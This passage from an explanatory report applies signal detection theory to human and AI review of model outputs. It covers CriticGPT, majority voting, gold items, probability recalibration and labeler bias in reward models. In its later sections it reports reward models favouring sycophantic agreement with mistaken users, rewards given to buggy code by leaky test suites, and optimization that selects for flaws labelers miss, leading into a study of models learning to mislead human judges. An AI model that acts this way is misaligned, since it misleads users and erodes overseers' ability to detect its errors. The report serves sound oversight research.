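Of these reasons, missing knowledge and difficult bugs lower sensitivity in signal detection terms, while writing fewer comments could reflect a higher criterion or an earlier end to the search. Writing fewer comments lowers the hit rate even if every comment is equally insightful. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of identifying the planted bug, independently of the others. A reviewer who writes one comment would catch 20% of the bugs, while one who writes four, CriticGPT's average at its usual setting, would catch 59%.

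CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time, though this doesn't measure how many flaws either kind of review caught.

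### Did the critic raise sensitivity?

A higher hit rate alone doesn't show that a critic helps labelers tell flawed outputs from sound ones. Suppose a labeler flags 50% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones without help, and 75% of flawed ones with a critic. If their false-alarm rate also rises from 10% to 27%, d' is unchanged and the critic has only made them more willing to flag. If it stays below 27%, the critic has improved their ability to tell the two apart.

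McAleese and colleagues didn't measure the false-alarm rate, or how often reviewers reject working code, because all the code in their two main test sets had a known bug. They instead counted reviews that contained an invented problem, which shows how reliable the comments are. A single review can both catch the real bug and invent another.

For each piece of code, CriticGPT generated 28 partial or complete critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for every problem it raised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims, much like moving a criterion along an ROC curve. On the naturally occurring bugs, teams of people and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any bonus setting, making fewer false or trivial claims for a given level of thoroughness. Adding a person to the critic therefore seems to have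 improved discrimination.

The evidence for giving a person the critic's help is weaker. Teams of a person and the critic found more real problems than people working alone, but also reported more that didn't exist. That could mean higher sensitivity, a lower criterion or both. McAleese and colleagues had no way to make unassisted people report more problems, so they had no curve for people working alone to compare the teams with.

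Another experiment used answers in ChatGPT's training data, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

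This suggests that the first contractors had missed real flaws, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Nobody had planted flaws in these answers, so some of the new objections could be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading a critique that describes a nonexistent bug.

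CriticGPT's training may also have biased it toward reporting bugs. Most of the code it trained on contained a planted bug, because that made it easier to tell good critiques from bad ones. A critic trained this way might learn to treat any code as buggy, as a labeler might after practicing on a set with too many flawed examples. The researchers included some unaltered code but don't report how the critic behaved on code known to be sound.

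### What people do with the critic's comments

Reviewers mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and less often added new ones. Their job had partly changed from searching for bugs to judging CriticGPT's claims about them. This explains how they could remove invented problems without making the reviews more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

The order of work could therefore matter. Suppose a labeler catches 50% of flaws alone, a critic catches 75%, and the labeler accepts 90% of the critic's correct comments. If the labeler only judges the comments, the pair catches about 68% of the flaws, fewer than the critic would alone. If the labeler searches first and then reads the comments, the pair catches about 84%, assuming their misses are independent. The gain will be smaller if they tend to miss the same subtle flaws. Searching first also takes longer, and the labeler's false alarms will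 add to the critic's unless the labeler filters them out.

A labeler may also infer too much when a critic reports no flaws. It is reasonable to pass an output more readily when a reliable critic has found nothing, as the earlier example with an automatic checker showed. It becomes a problem when the labeler overestimates how much the critic catches, or stops reading the output carefully.

### Later code reviewers

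In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI system that reviews proposed code changes. They consider methods like CriticGPT's too simple for practical use, partly because CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. The newer reviewer can examine the whole codebase and run programs.

Their results distinguish the two effects more clearly, though only for the AI reviewer and not for the people who use it. When instructed to report everything it could find, rather than only serious problems it was sure of, the reviewer found more real bugs but also made more spurious comments, which is a change of criterion. Giving a model access to the codebase and the ability to run code let it catch more critical issues while raising fewer false alarms. A change of criterion can't produce both improvements. This study did count incorrect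 comments, because people evaluated the comments made on recent changes to public software projects.

Trębacz and colleagues chose a fairly high criterion for everyday use, because developers ignore a tool that often raises false alarms. They want each comment to satisfy

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

This is close to the rule for labelers derived earlier, with an extra term for the time a person spends checking the comment. In the earlier example, where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was about 9%. If having to check a comment is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold doubles to about 18%. A critic that helps labelers should therefore have a higher threshold when its comments take longer to check.

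In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These percentages only roughly show how often the comments were right, since an author may accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs it found, but they used only problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test left out any bug the earlier reviewer had missed.

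## Does combining many labelers' answers remove a bias they share?

A developer can ask several labelers to check the same output and accept the majority's answer. This removes many of the mistakes that labelers make independently, because the others usually outvote the person who slipped, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them make.

### What a majority vote does to hits and false alarms

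Suppose each labeler catches a certain flaw with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three catches it if all three flag it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority's hit rate is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. The same formula gives the majority's false-alarm rate.

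| Chance that one labeler flags the output | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 2.3% | 0.2% | about 0.001% |

A panel of labeler A's, who each flag 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones, catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than one A alone. A panel of three labeler B's still misses half of the flaws, but its false-alarm rate is 0.2%, down from 2.3% for a single B. The B panel's d' rises from 2 to about 3, so voting makes it better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but its c also rises, from 1 to about 1.5.

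B's panel has this problem even though its members err independently. Another problem arises when all the labelers find the same flaws hard to spot. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each labeler catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. One labeler catches 50% overall. A majority vote of seven also catches 50% overall, but it catches 97% of the obvious flaws and 3% of the subtle ones. Most of the labelers agree that the subtly flawed outputs are sound. Agreement can reflect either a correct label or a shared bias, and *JABER* (2026) proposes a way to keep both possibilities open.

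Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding people. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

[p(1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the votes are uncorrelated, the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of voters N grows. If they have a positive correlation ρ, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, nine voters provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more voters can never provide more than five independent ones would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

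### When larger majorities miss more

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, March 2026), the blood cell research mentioned earlier, examined how voting works when targets are rare. Study 1 reanalyzed data from students who had classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In another, 57 students started with balanced blocks and then saw blocks in which 10% or 90% of the cells were cancerous. The students knew the percentage before each block and got no feedback after the practice trials.

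To imitate a panel, the researchers drew seven students' answers to an image at random and took the majority, repeating this 100 times for each image. Panels showed the same low-prevalence effect as individuals, but they made fewer misses and false alarms, except for misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90%. At 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and panels missed more as their size increased from one student to three, five and seven.

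If every cell had been equally hard, the miss rate would have risen only slightly, from 51.1% for one student to about 52.4% for a majority vote of seven. More importantly, the vote was no better than one student at catching rare cancers. Voting still helped when 25% of cells were cancerous, because individual students then identified most of the cancerous cells correctly.

### Changing the gold items

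Labelers who work under the same conditions can acquire the same bias. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed this with blood-cell images in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Novices completed a block with feedback in which cancerous cells became rare, and then a block without feedback in which half of the cells were cancerous. Their average c in the block without feedback was 0.89, whereas novices who had not yet had the feedback block started at 0.04. Medical professionals shifted in the same direction, but less.

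Study 2 by Epping and colleagues tested whether different feedback would help. It ran on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. One-third of the images were gold items. Workers saw the right answer after labeling each one, and their results on these items decided who won. The other two-thirds were the real labeling task, and 20% of those images showed cancerous cells in every condition.

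The researchers divided 290 workers into four groups. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the gold items for two groups and 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that a cell was cancerous. Going from 20% to 50% in the gold items raised the share of cancerous cells across all the images only from 20% to 30%, but workers learned the right answers only for the gold items.

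With balanced gold items, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work and raised more false alarms. Their errors were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms, whether they answered yes or no or stated probabilities. The same was true of panels of nine. This pattern suggests that the balanced gold items mainly shifted the workers' criterion, which is an improvement only if misses are bad enough relative to false alarms. At 20% prevalence, a neutral criterion is best when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier calculation for labeler A.

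The idea came from visual search experiments that used bursts of frequent targets. Caruso and colleagues explain that people who get feedback only during the bursts use them to estimate how common targets are overall. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the bursts left d' about the same in one of the original experiments. They also report that having two people search the same images helped little, because the two tended to miss the same targets. Later studies differ on whether a second searcher helps.

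Chen and Howe compared two ways to use the same amount of labor. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. A reviewer then checked the reported targets, and a second reviewer checked the ones the first had rejected. The extra targets lowered the whole procedure's threshold for reporting a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity. With only seven pairs of initial searchers, the experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement.

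Gold items may also help only with the kinds of flaw they contain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a rare T or O, with extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback. The extra displays helped students find a target that often appeared in them, but not one that never did. Gold items that contain only invented sources might therefore do little to help labelers notice faulty arithmetic.

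### Correcting stated probabilities

Epping and colleagues also adjusted the stated probabilities afterwards, using the gold items to estimate how far they were from the truth. If p is the original probability and f the corrected one, their recalibration formula is

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β.

ln[p / (1 − p)] is the log odds, which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Multiplying it by an α above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, and adding a positive β raises all of them. If α is 1 and β is 0, the probabilities stay the same. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the known answers.

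For example, suppose nine workers' average probability for a cell is 36%, α is 3, and β is 2.8. The log odds of 36% are ln(0.36/0.64), or about −0.575. Multiplying by 3 and adding 2.8 gives about 1.07, which is a probability of about 75%. This is above 50%, so the cell's label changes from healthy to cancerous. These values of α and β are illustrative, but the size of the correction is realistic. In one of the study's sets of averaged labels, about 75% of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous.

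The researchers corrected each worker's probabilities separately, averaged nine workers' corrected probabilities, and then corrected the averages. The table shows the results when 20% of the gold items were cancerous, with a label above 50% counted as a flag.

| Label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, yes/no or stated probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One worker, corrected probability | about 60% | about 3% |
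| Nine workers, share who said yes | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine workers, average stated probability | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Nine workers, average of corrected probabilities | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine workers, average corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Simple voting helped here because individuals caught more than half of the cancerous cells. But if workers' errors had been independent and every cell equally hard, voting would have reduced misses to between 17% and 27%, rather than the actual 28%. Averaging the stated probabilities worked better than counting votes because it distinguishes a worker who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be cancerous from one who says 5%, while a yes/no vote counts them the same.

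The increase in misses to about 60% after individual correction is close to what signal detection theory predicts, so it need not mean the correction failed. The midpoints of the ranges in the first row imply a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. At 20% prevalence, the most accurate criterion for that d' is about 0.94, which would give 58% misses and 5% false alarms. When four cells in five are healthy, an accurate probability based on one non-expert's impression will often be below 50%, even for a cancerous cell. Epping and colleagues add that individual corrections can be unstable when workers see few gold items. A worker who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 cancerous gold items.

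Averaging then creates a new error. Suppose that 20% of cells are cancerous and three workers, using independent evidence, each correctly put the probability for one cell at 40%. Each worker's evidence has raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of about 2.7. Applying that factor three times gives odds of about 4.7, or a probability of 83%, but the average is still 40% because averaging doesn't add up the independent evidence. The second correction makes up for this by fitting α and β to the averages.

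For any one set of averages, the second correction doesn't change which cells look most suspicious as long as α is positive, so it moves the panel's criterion without changing its sensitivity. With the α and β in the example, it gives the same yes/no labels as flagging every cell whose average exceeds 28%. The low rates of both errors also depend on having nine people's evidence, and misses fell as the panel grew. Epping and colleagues did not test averaging the original probabilities and correcting only the average, so it isn't clear whether correcting each worker first was necessary.

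Averages and vote shares are also too cautious in other kinds of labeling. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 sets of human labels, including image labels, sentiment and toxic comments. The share of votes for the winning answer was usually too low as an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. If a thousand independent voters are each right 70% of the time, about 70% of them will choose the right answer, but the majority is almost certain to be correct.

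Singer and colleagues tested temperature scaling, a common correction that, for yes/no labels, is the formula above with β fixed at zero. It can make a panel more or less confident, but it can't move a label across 50%. If the panel's members share a reluctance to flag, the correction needs a nonzero β so that it can move labels across 50%.

### What the image classifiers learned

Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on the panels' labels and scored them against the true answers on images left out of training. When the gold items were 20% cancerous, classifiers trained on yes/no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, while the panels had missed 28%. The classifiers therefore reproduced most of the bias, but perhaps not all of it. They may have correctly classified some cells of the sort the panels missed because those cells resembled others that the panels had labeled correctly,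 or they may have flagged more cells of both kinds, cancerous and noncancerous.

The classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than their training labels in every condition. The researchers measured accuracy with expected calibration error, which groups similar probabilities together and averages the gap between the stated probability and the actual share of cancerous cells. The error was far lower for classifiers trained on the twice-corrected labels than for the others, and with 20% gold items those classifiers also missed the fewest cancerous cells. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, from a related project, also found that classifiers trained on corrected probabilities were more accurate and agreed better with experts.

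### From blood cells to AI outputs

The arithmetic of voting applies to any yes-or-no judgment. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages in the previous section caught about a third of the flawed drafts. If every flaw had been equally hard to notice, a majority vote among three such doctors would have caught only about 26%.

Experiments on telling AI-made faces from real ones show that correction can also help when people misread the evidence. In *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Hegeman and Trueblood (2024) found that simple averaging failed but that averaging individually corrected judgments worked. In an earlier experiment that they reanalyzed, people recognized only 31.5% of AI-made White faces. If AI-made faces look more human to someone than real ones do, a negative α can reverse that person's judgments and make them useful. Half of the images used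 for the correction were AI-made, so accurate probabilities would not have been mostly below 50%, whereas those for the rare cancerous cells were.

The evidence on averaging people's judgments of faces without correction is mixed. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary viewers were right 50.7% of the time, and combining the answers of eight of them did not improve accuracy. Combining the answers of eight people with exceptional face-recognition skills, who averaged 57.3% individually, did improve it. *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (Kramer and Cartledge, 2024) also reports a benefit from combining people's ratings.

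Epping's correction may not work as well on long answers or code. A blood cell fits in one small image, while an AI output can contain many kinds of flaw, some of which depend on facts that no labeler knows. If a false claim looks as plausible as a true one to every labeler, both will get the same average, and the formula will give both the same corrected value.

A bias that depends on style causes a similar problem. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers under-reported errors more in assertive writing. A single α and β would apply the same correction to assertive and cautious outputs, so the estimated chance of a flaw would be too low for assertive outputs and perhaps too high for cautious ones. A developer could fit a separate correction for each style, but would need enough gold items in each. Judgments of tone or helpfulness often have no agreed right answer, so there may be nothing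 to fit the correction to.

Time is another difference. The DiagnosUs workers judged single images, and it was practical to collect nine judgments of each. At the pace of the code reviewers in the CriticGPT study, nine reviews of one program would take a full working day.

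## How does labelers' bias enter a reward model?

A reward model learns to predict labelers' judgments, so it can learn their errors too. The blood-cell classifiers described earlier reproduced most of the misses in their training labels. The harm depends mainly on whether errors are equally common in all kinds of output or more common in some. It also depends on whether labelers judged outputs one at a time or in pairs.

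### Pass-or-fail labels

Let P(flawed) be the chance that an output is flawed, given everything the reward model can read in it. A labeler can flag the output in two ways. It may be flawed and the labeler catches the flaw, which has probability H × P(flawed). Or it may be sound and the labeler raises a false alarm, which has probability FA × [1 − P(flawed)]. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

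P(flag) = FA + (H − FA) × P(flawed).

This is a straight line that runs from the false-alarm rate to the hit rate, with slope H − FA. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns P(flag) rather than P(flawed). The table shows what it would learn from each of the three labelers in the first section.

| Chance that the output is flawed | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Flagged by C |
|---|---|---|---|
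| 0% | 16% | 2% | 31% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 45% | 65% |
| 100% | 84% | 50% | 69% |

Every column compresses the true probabilities, and B's also shifts them down. A developer who rejected outputs with a predicted flag rate above 50% would reject nothing if the labels came from B. But every column rises with the chance of a flaw, so the outputs stay in the right order, which is all a developer needs to pick the best of several outputs.

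*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) makes the same point about the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a scoring rule ranks items. If label errors depend only on whether an item is truly positive or negative, the rule that ranks best on the corrupted labels also ranks best on the clean ones.

Errors of this kind still increase the number of labels needed, because a flatter line is harder to detect amid random variation. Suppose a developer wants to tell a group of outputs that are 10% flawed from a group that are 30% flawed. To reach the same certainty as with perfect labels, the developer would need about three times as many labels from either A or B, so B's reluctance to flag makes almost no difference here. C's lower sensitivity raises the requirement to about eleven times as many.

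### The same slope in automatic checking

H − FA also appears in research on training with automatic checkers, such as programs that run tests on a model's code. Researchers in that field call it Youden's index and write it as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. These shares are 1 − FA and 1 − H, so the difference is H − FA.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that errors mainly slow learning down when this number is positive, but wrong answers become dominant when it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why a constant tendency to accept wrong answers does little harm. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers, which removes the constant and leaves a signal scaled by the slope.

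*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with different rates of misses and false alarms. With both rates at 5%, the best average test score during training was 0.892. Raising only the misses to 50% gave 0.878, and raising only the false alarms gave 0.896. With both at 50%, where the checker's verdict carries no information, the score was 0.781. Nearly all these settings were run only once, so the small differences mean little, but a checker with one high error rate clearly did much less damage than an uninformative one.

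Natural errors can be less evenly spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accepted some wrong programs, and found that training did not increase the share of such programs on average. But close to half of the reward that the tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks that an average error rate would not have revealed.

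### When some flaws are easier to miss

The straight line requires H and FA to be the same for every output. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a more general version in which both rates can vary between outputs. The formula looks the same, but each output has its own line, so two outputs on different lines can end up in the wrong order.

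| Output | Chance of a flaw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording | 30% | 84% | 16% | 36% |
| Assertive wording | 60% | 50% | 2.3% | 31% |
| At risk of an obvious flaw | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| At risk of a subtle flaw | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |

In the first two rows, a labeler treats cautious outputs as A would and assertive ones as B would. The labeler's d' is 2 for both styles, and only the criterion differs. A reward model would still score the assertive output higher, though it is twice as likely to be flawed. An assertive output would need a 71% chance of a flaw to score as low as the cautious one. The crowdworkers who under-reported errors in assertive writing could have produced labels like these.

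In the last two rows, the labeler uses one standard but has trouble seeing subtle flaws. The output with the higher chance of a flaw again looks better. More labels of the same kind would not help in either case, because they would only measure the wrong flag rates more precisely.

The ranking of outputs can stay correct even when labelers' errors are uneven. Menon and colleagues prove that it does if labelers make most of their errors on outputs that really are close to a toss-up and fewest on clear cases, and if the difference between the two error rates meets a technical condition. That may describe borderline judgments about tone, but it doesn't fit an invented source that looks genuine, because the output is certainly flawed and labelers still pass it.

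They also consider labelers who are equally likely to misjudge a flawed output and a sound one, with an error rate below one half that varies from output to output. The labels still correctly show which outputs are more likely flawed than sound, but this works only for a cut-off of 50%. A developer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm wants to reject outputs with more than a 9% chance of a flaw. The matching cut-off on the predicted flag rate would be about 17% for outputs that labelers misjudge 10% of the time, and about 34% for outputs that they misjudge 30% of the time. The developer therefore needs to know the error rate for each output to apply the right cut-off.

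Labelers' error rates can also differ between requests, for example if they are careful about cooking questions and careless about legal ones. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) gives no guarantee for this case without further assumptions, because arbitrary differences in error rates between requests can make the worse of two scoring rules look better.

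### Choosing between two outputs

Developers often ask labelers which of two outputs is better, which removes one kind of bias. Suppose one output is flawed and the other is sound. As before, the evidence from the flawed one follows a bell curve centered at +d'/2, and the evidence from the sound one a bell curve centered at −d'/2. Call the two amounts of evidence x₁ and x₂. A labeler with criterion c might judge each output by how far it lies above or below c, and then reject the one that comes out worse. But

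(x₁ − c) − (x₂ − c) = x₁ − x₂,

so the criterion cancels. A strict labeler and a lenient one with the same d' will make the same choices on average.

The difference x₁ − x₂ has an average of d'. Its variance is 2, the sum of the two variances of 1, so its standard deviation is √2. The labeler chooses correctly when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(correct) = Φ(d'/√2).

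Φ is the inverse of the function z and gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. This gives the 76% at d' = 1 and the 92% at d' = 2 from the first section.

A preference for one style doesn't cancel, because it affects only one of the outputs. If the flawed output is written in a style that lowers its evidence by b, the average difference falls to d' − b, and

P(correct) = Φ((d' − b)/√2).

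| Pull towards the flawed output's style, b | Correct choices at d' = 1 | Correct choices at d' = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 64% |

At d' = 1 and b = 1.5, labelers choose the flawed output most of the time, and a majority vote would make that error even more likely. In a pass-or-fail task, the same bias would appear as a criterion that is higher by b for outputs in the favored style. Comparisons therefore remove the effect of a labeler's general strictness, but not the effect of strictness that varies with the output.

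An ordinary accuracy check can easily miss this bias. When the output without the flaw has the favored style instead, the preference helps, and at d' = 1 and b = 0.5 the labeler is right about 86% of the time. If the flawed output has the favored style in half of a set of gold pairs, the labeler would average 75% across the set, almost the same as the 76% of a labeler with no such preference. To detect the bias, the developer would have to score the two halves separately.

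### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out before proposing an extension. It gives each output a score r and assumes that labelers prefer the first of two outputs with probability

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two outputs' scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The curve that converts this difference into the probability of a choice has a slightly different shape from Φ but serves the same purpose.

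Inverting the formula gives a score difference of ln[p/(1 − p)] for any choice rate p. When labelers with d' = 1 and no style preference choose the sound output 76% of the time, it scores about 1.15 higher than the flawed one. If they have a bias of b = 0.5 towards the flawed output's style, the difference shrinks to about 0.57. When two outputs are equally good and only one has the favored style, labelers choose that one 64% of the time, and it scores about 0.57 higher. The reward model can't distinguish this style bonus from a real difference in quality using the choices alone.

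A labeler's habit of favoring whichever output comes first is less dangerous if the order is random, because it then adds errors without giving any kind of output a consistent advantage.

### Experiments with distorted ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well a reward model tolerates distorted labels. Each label compared two outputs on a seven-step scale, from much worse to much better. Their method learns a score for each output and the cut-offs between the steps, much as signal detection theory models a rating scale as a series of criteria.

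They distorted the ratings in two ways and trained a new model each time. The first distortion moved a rating one step up or down with equal probability, and the second replaced it with a random one. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better output higher. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Share of ratings distorted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
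|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 25% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 75% | 81% | 72% |
| 100% | 85% | 53% |

Moving every rating by one step had little effect, while replacing ratings at random did steadily more damage. The one-step moves also had little effect on a second benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues call these moves a systematic shift and suggest that the learned cut-offs compensate for it.

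The experiment doesn't quite test that explanation. Each rating was as likely to go up as down, so the changes mostly canceled out over many examples and left no consistent shift for the reward model to learn. The changes were also unrelated to an output's style or how subtle its flaws were. The results support the argument that small errors leave the ranking intact when they are equally likely in either direction, but they provide little evidence about labelers who are all biased in the same direction on the same kind of output.

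### Biases in finished reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in four strong, recent reward models and one older one. Most of their tests used questions with known answers, so a preference for the wrong answer was clearly an error.

To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect solution, a correct one of about 170 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. The older model clearly preferred the padded solutions. Several of the newer models sometimes preferred a short incorrect solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the usual preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Some biases in a reward model therefore do not come directly from labelers.

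Hedging lowered scores in all five models. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, which is the reverse of what a developer should want. Labelers who are slower to find errors in assertive writing would bias a reward model in this direction.

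The models' preferences also varied with the position of the correct answer in a list of options, by between 2% and 28% depending on the model. These options appear inside a single response, so showing labelers two whole responses in random order would not necessarily prevent this effect.

The clearest failures concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases (24% to 58% for the four newer models). A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced the biases related to length and hedging, but it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right.

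All five also showed weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

These measurements show what the finished reward models prefer, but not where the preferences came from. The study did not compare the models' preferences with the judgments of the people who labeled their training data. A preference could come from the language model underlying the reward model or from AI-written training examples, as well as from the labelers.

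### A small shift shared by many labelers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments, usually through a reward model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that labelers who work under stress or read distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. This could be another source of bias, but they offer no direct evidence that it has happened in any real labeling project.

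Their illustration shows how a modest effect could persist even with many labels. Suppose labelers would normally split evenly between two responses. If 20% of the judgments come from labelers under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall preference for it rises from 50% to 53%. This is a score difference of about 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry model, or a pull of only about b = 0.1 in the terms used above.

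Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the 3-point shift. If shared working conditions create a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 labelers, 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not make it larger.

### How optimization enlarges a bias

A score difference of 0.12 or 0.57 does nothing until a developer trains a model to earn high scores. The usual method rewards the model for high scores and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of each output after training is proportional to

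(probability before training) × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of the optimization. An advantage of 0.57 therefore multiplies an output's odds, relative to an otherwise similar output, by e^(0.57β). The table follows a style that starts out in 10% of a model's outputs and has no other effect on the score.

| Optimization strength, β | Share of outputs if the style adds 0.12 | Share if it adds 0.57 |
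|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 17% | 66% |
| 10 | 27% | 97% |

A preference that looks negligible in the labels can become obvious in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when optimization is weak, training makes a trait more common if the reward model scores outputs with the trait higher on average. When optimization is strong, the highest scores matter most, so a few sycophantic answers with exceptional scores can make sycophancy more common even if sycophantic answers score worse on average. Training barely changes how common a trait is if the original model almost never or almost always shows it, because there is little variation to select from.

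The same result holds when a developer generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that higher scores for agreement were common, and that these score differences predicted whether training would make a model more sycophantic.

### Selection for flaws that labelers miss

Optimization also changes which flaws remain. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are sound, 10% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a subtle one. Labelers catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. The developer trains a new model to imitate only the outputs that labelers did not flag, then repeats the process once.

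| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Flaws that labelers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| After one round | 88% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 91% | 0.5% | 8% | 24% |

The model's share of flawed outputs has fallen from 20% to about 9%. But labelers now catch only a quarter of the remaining flaws, because nearly all of them are subtle. If the developer calculated d' and c for the labelers before and after this improvement, d' would fall from about 1.6 to 0.9 and c would rise from about 0.8 to 1.2. The labelers would appear to have become worse at spotting flaws and more reluctant to flag them, although they had not changed.

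In this example, the model can always produce more sound outputs. But if a task is too hard for it, the model may be able to gain approval only by making wrong answers more convincing.

### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The study used small models that are now long out of date, but unlike the studies of reward models above, it measured people's errors before and after the models were trained.

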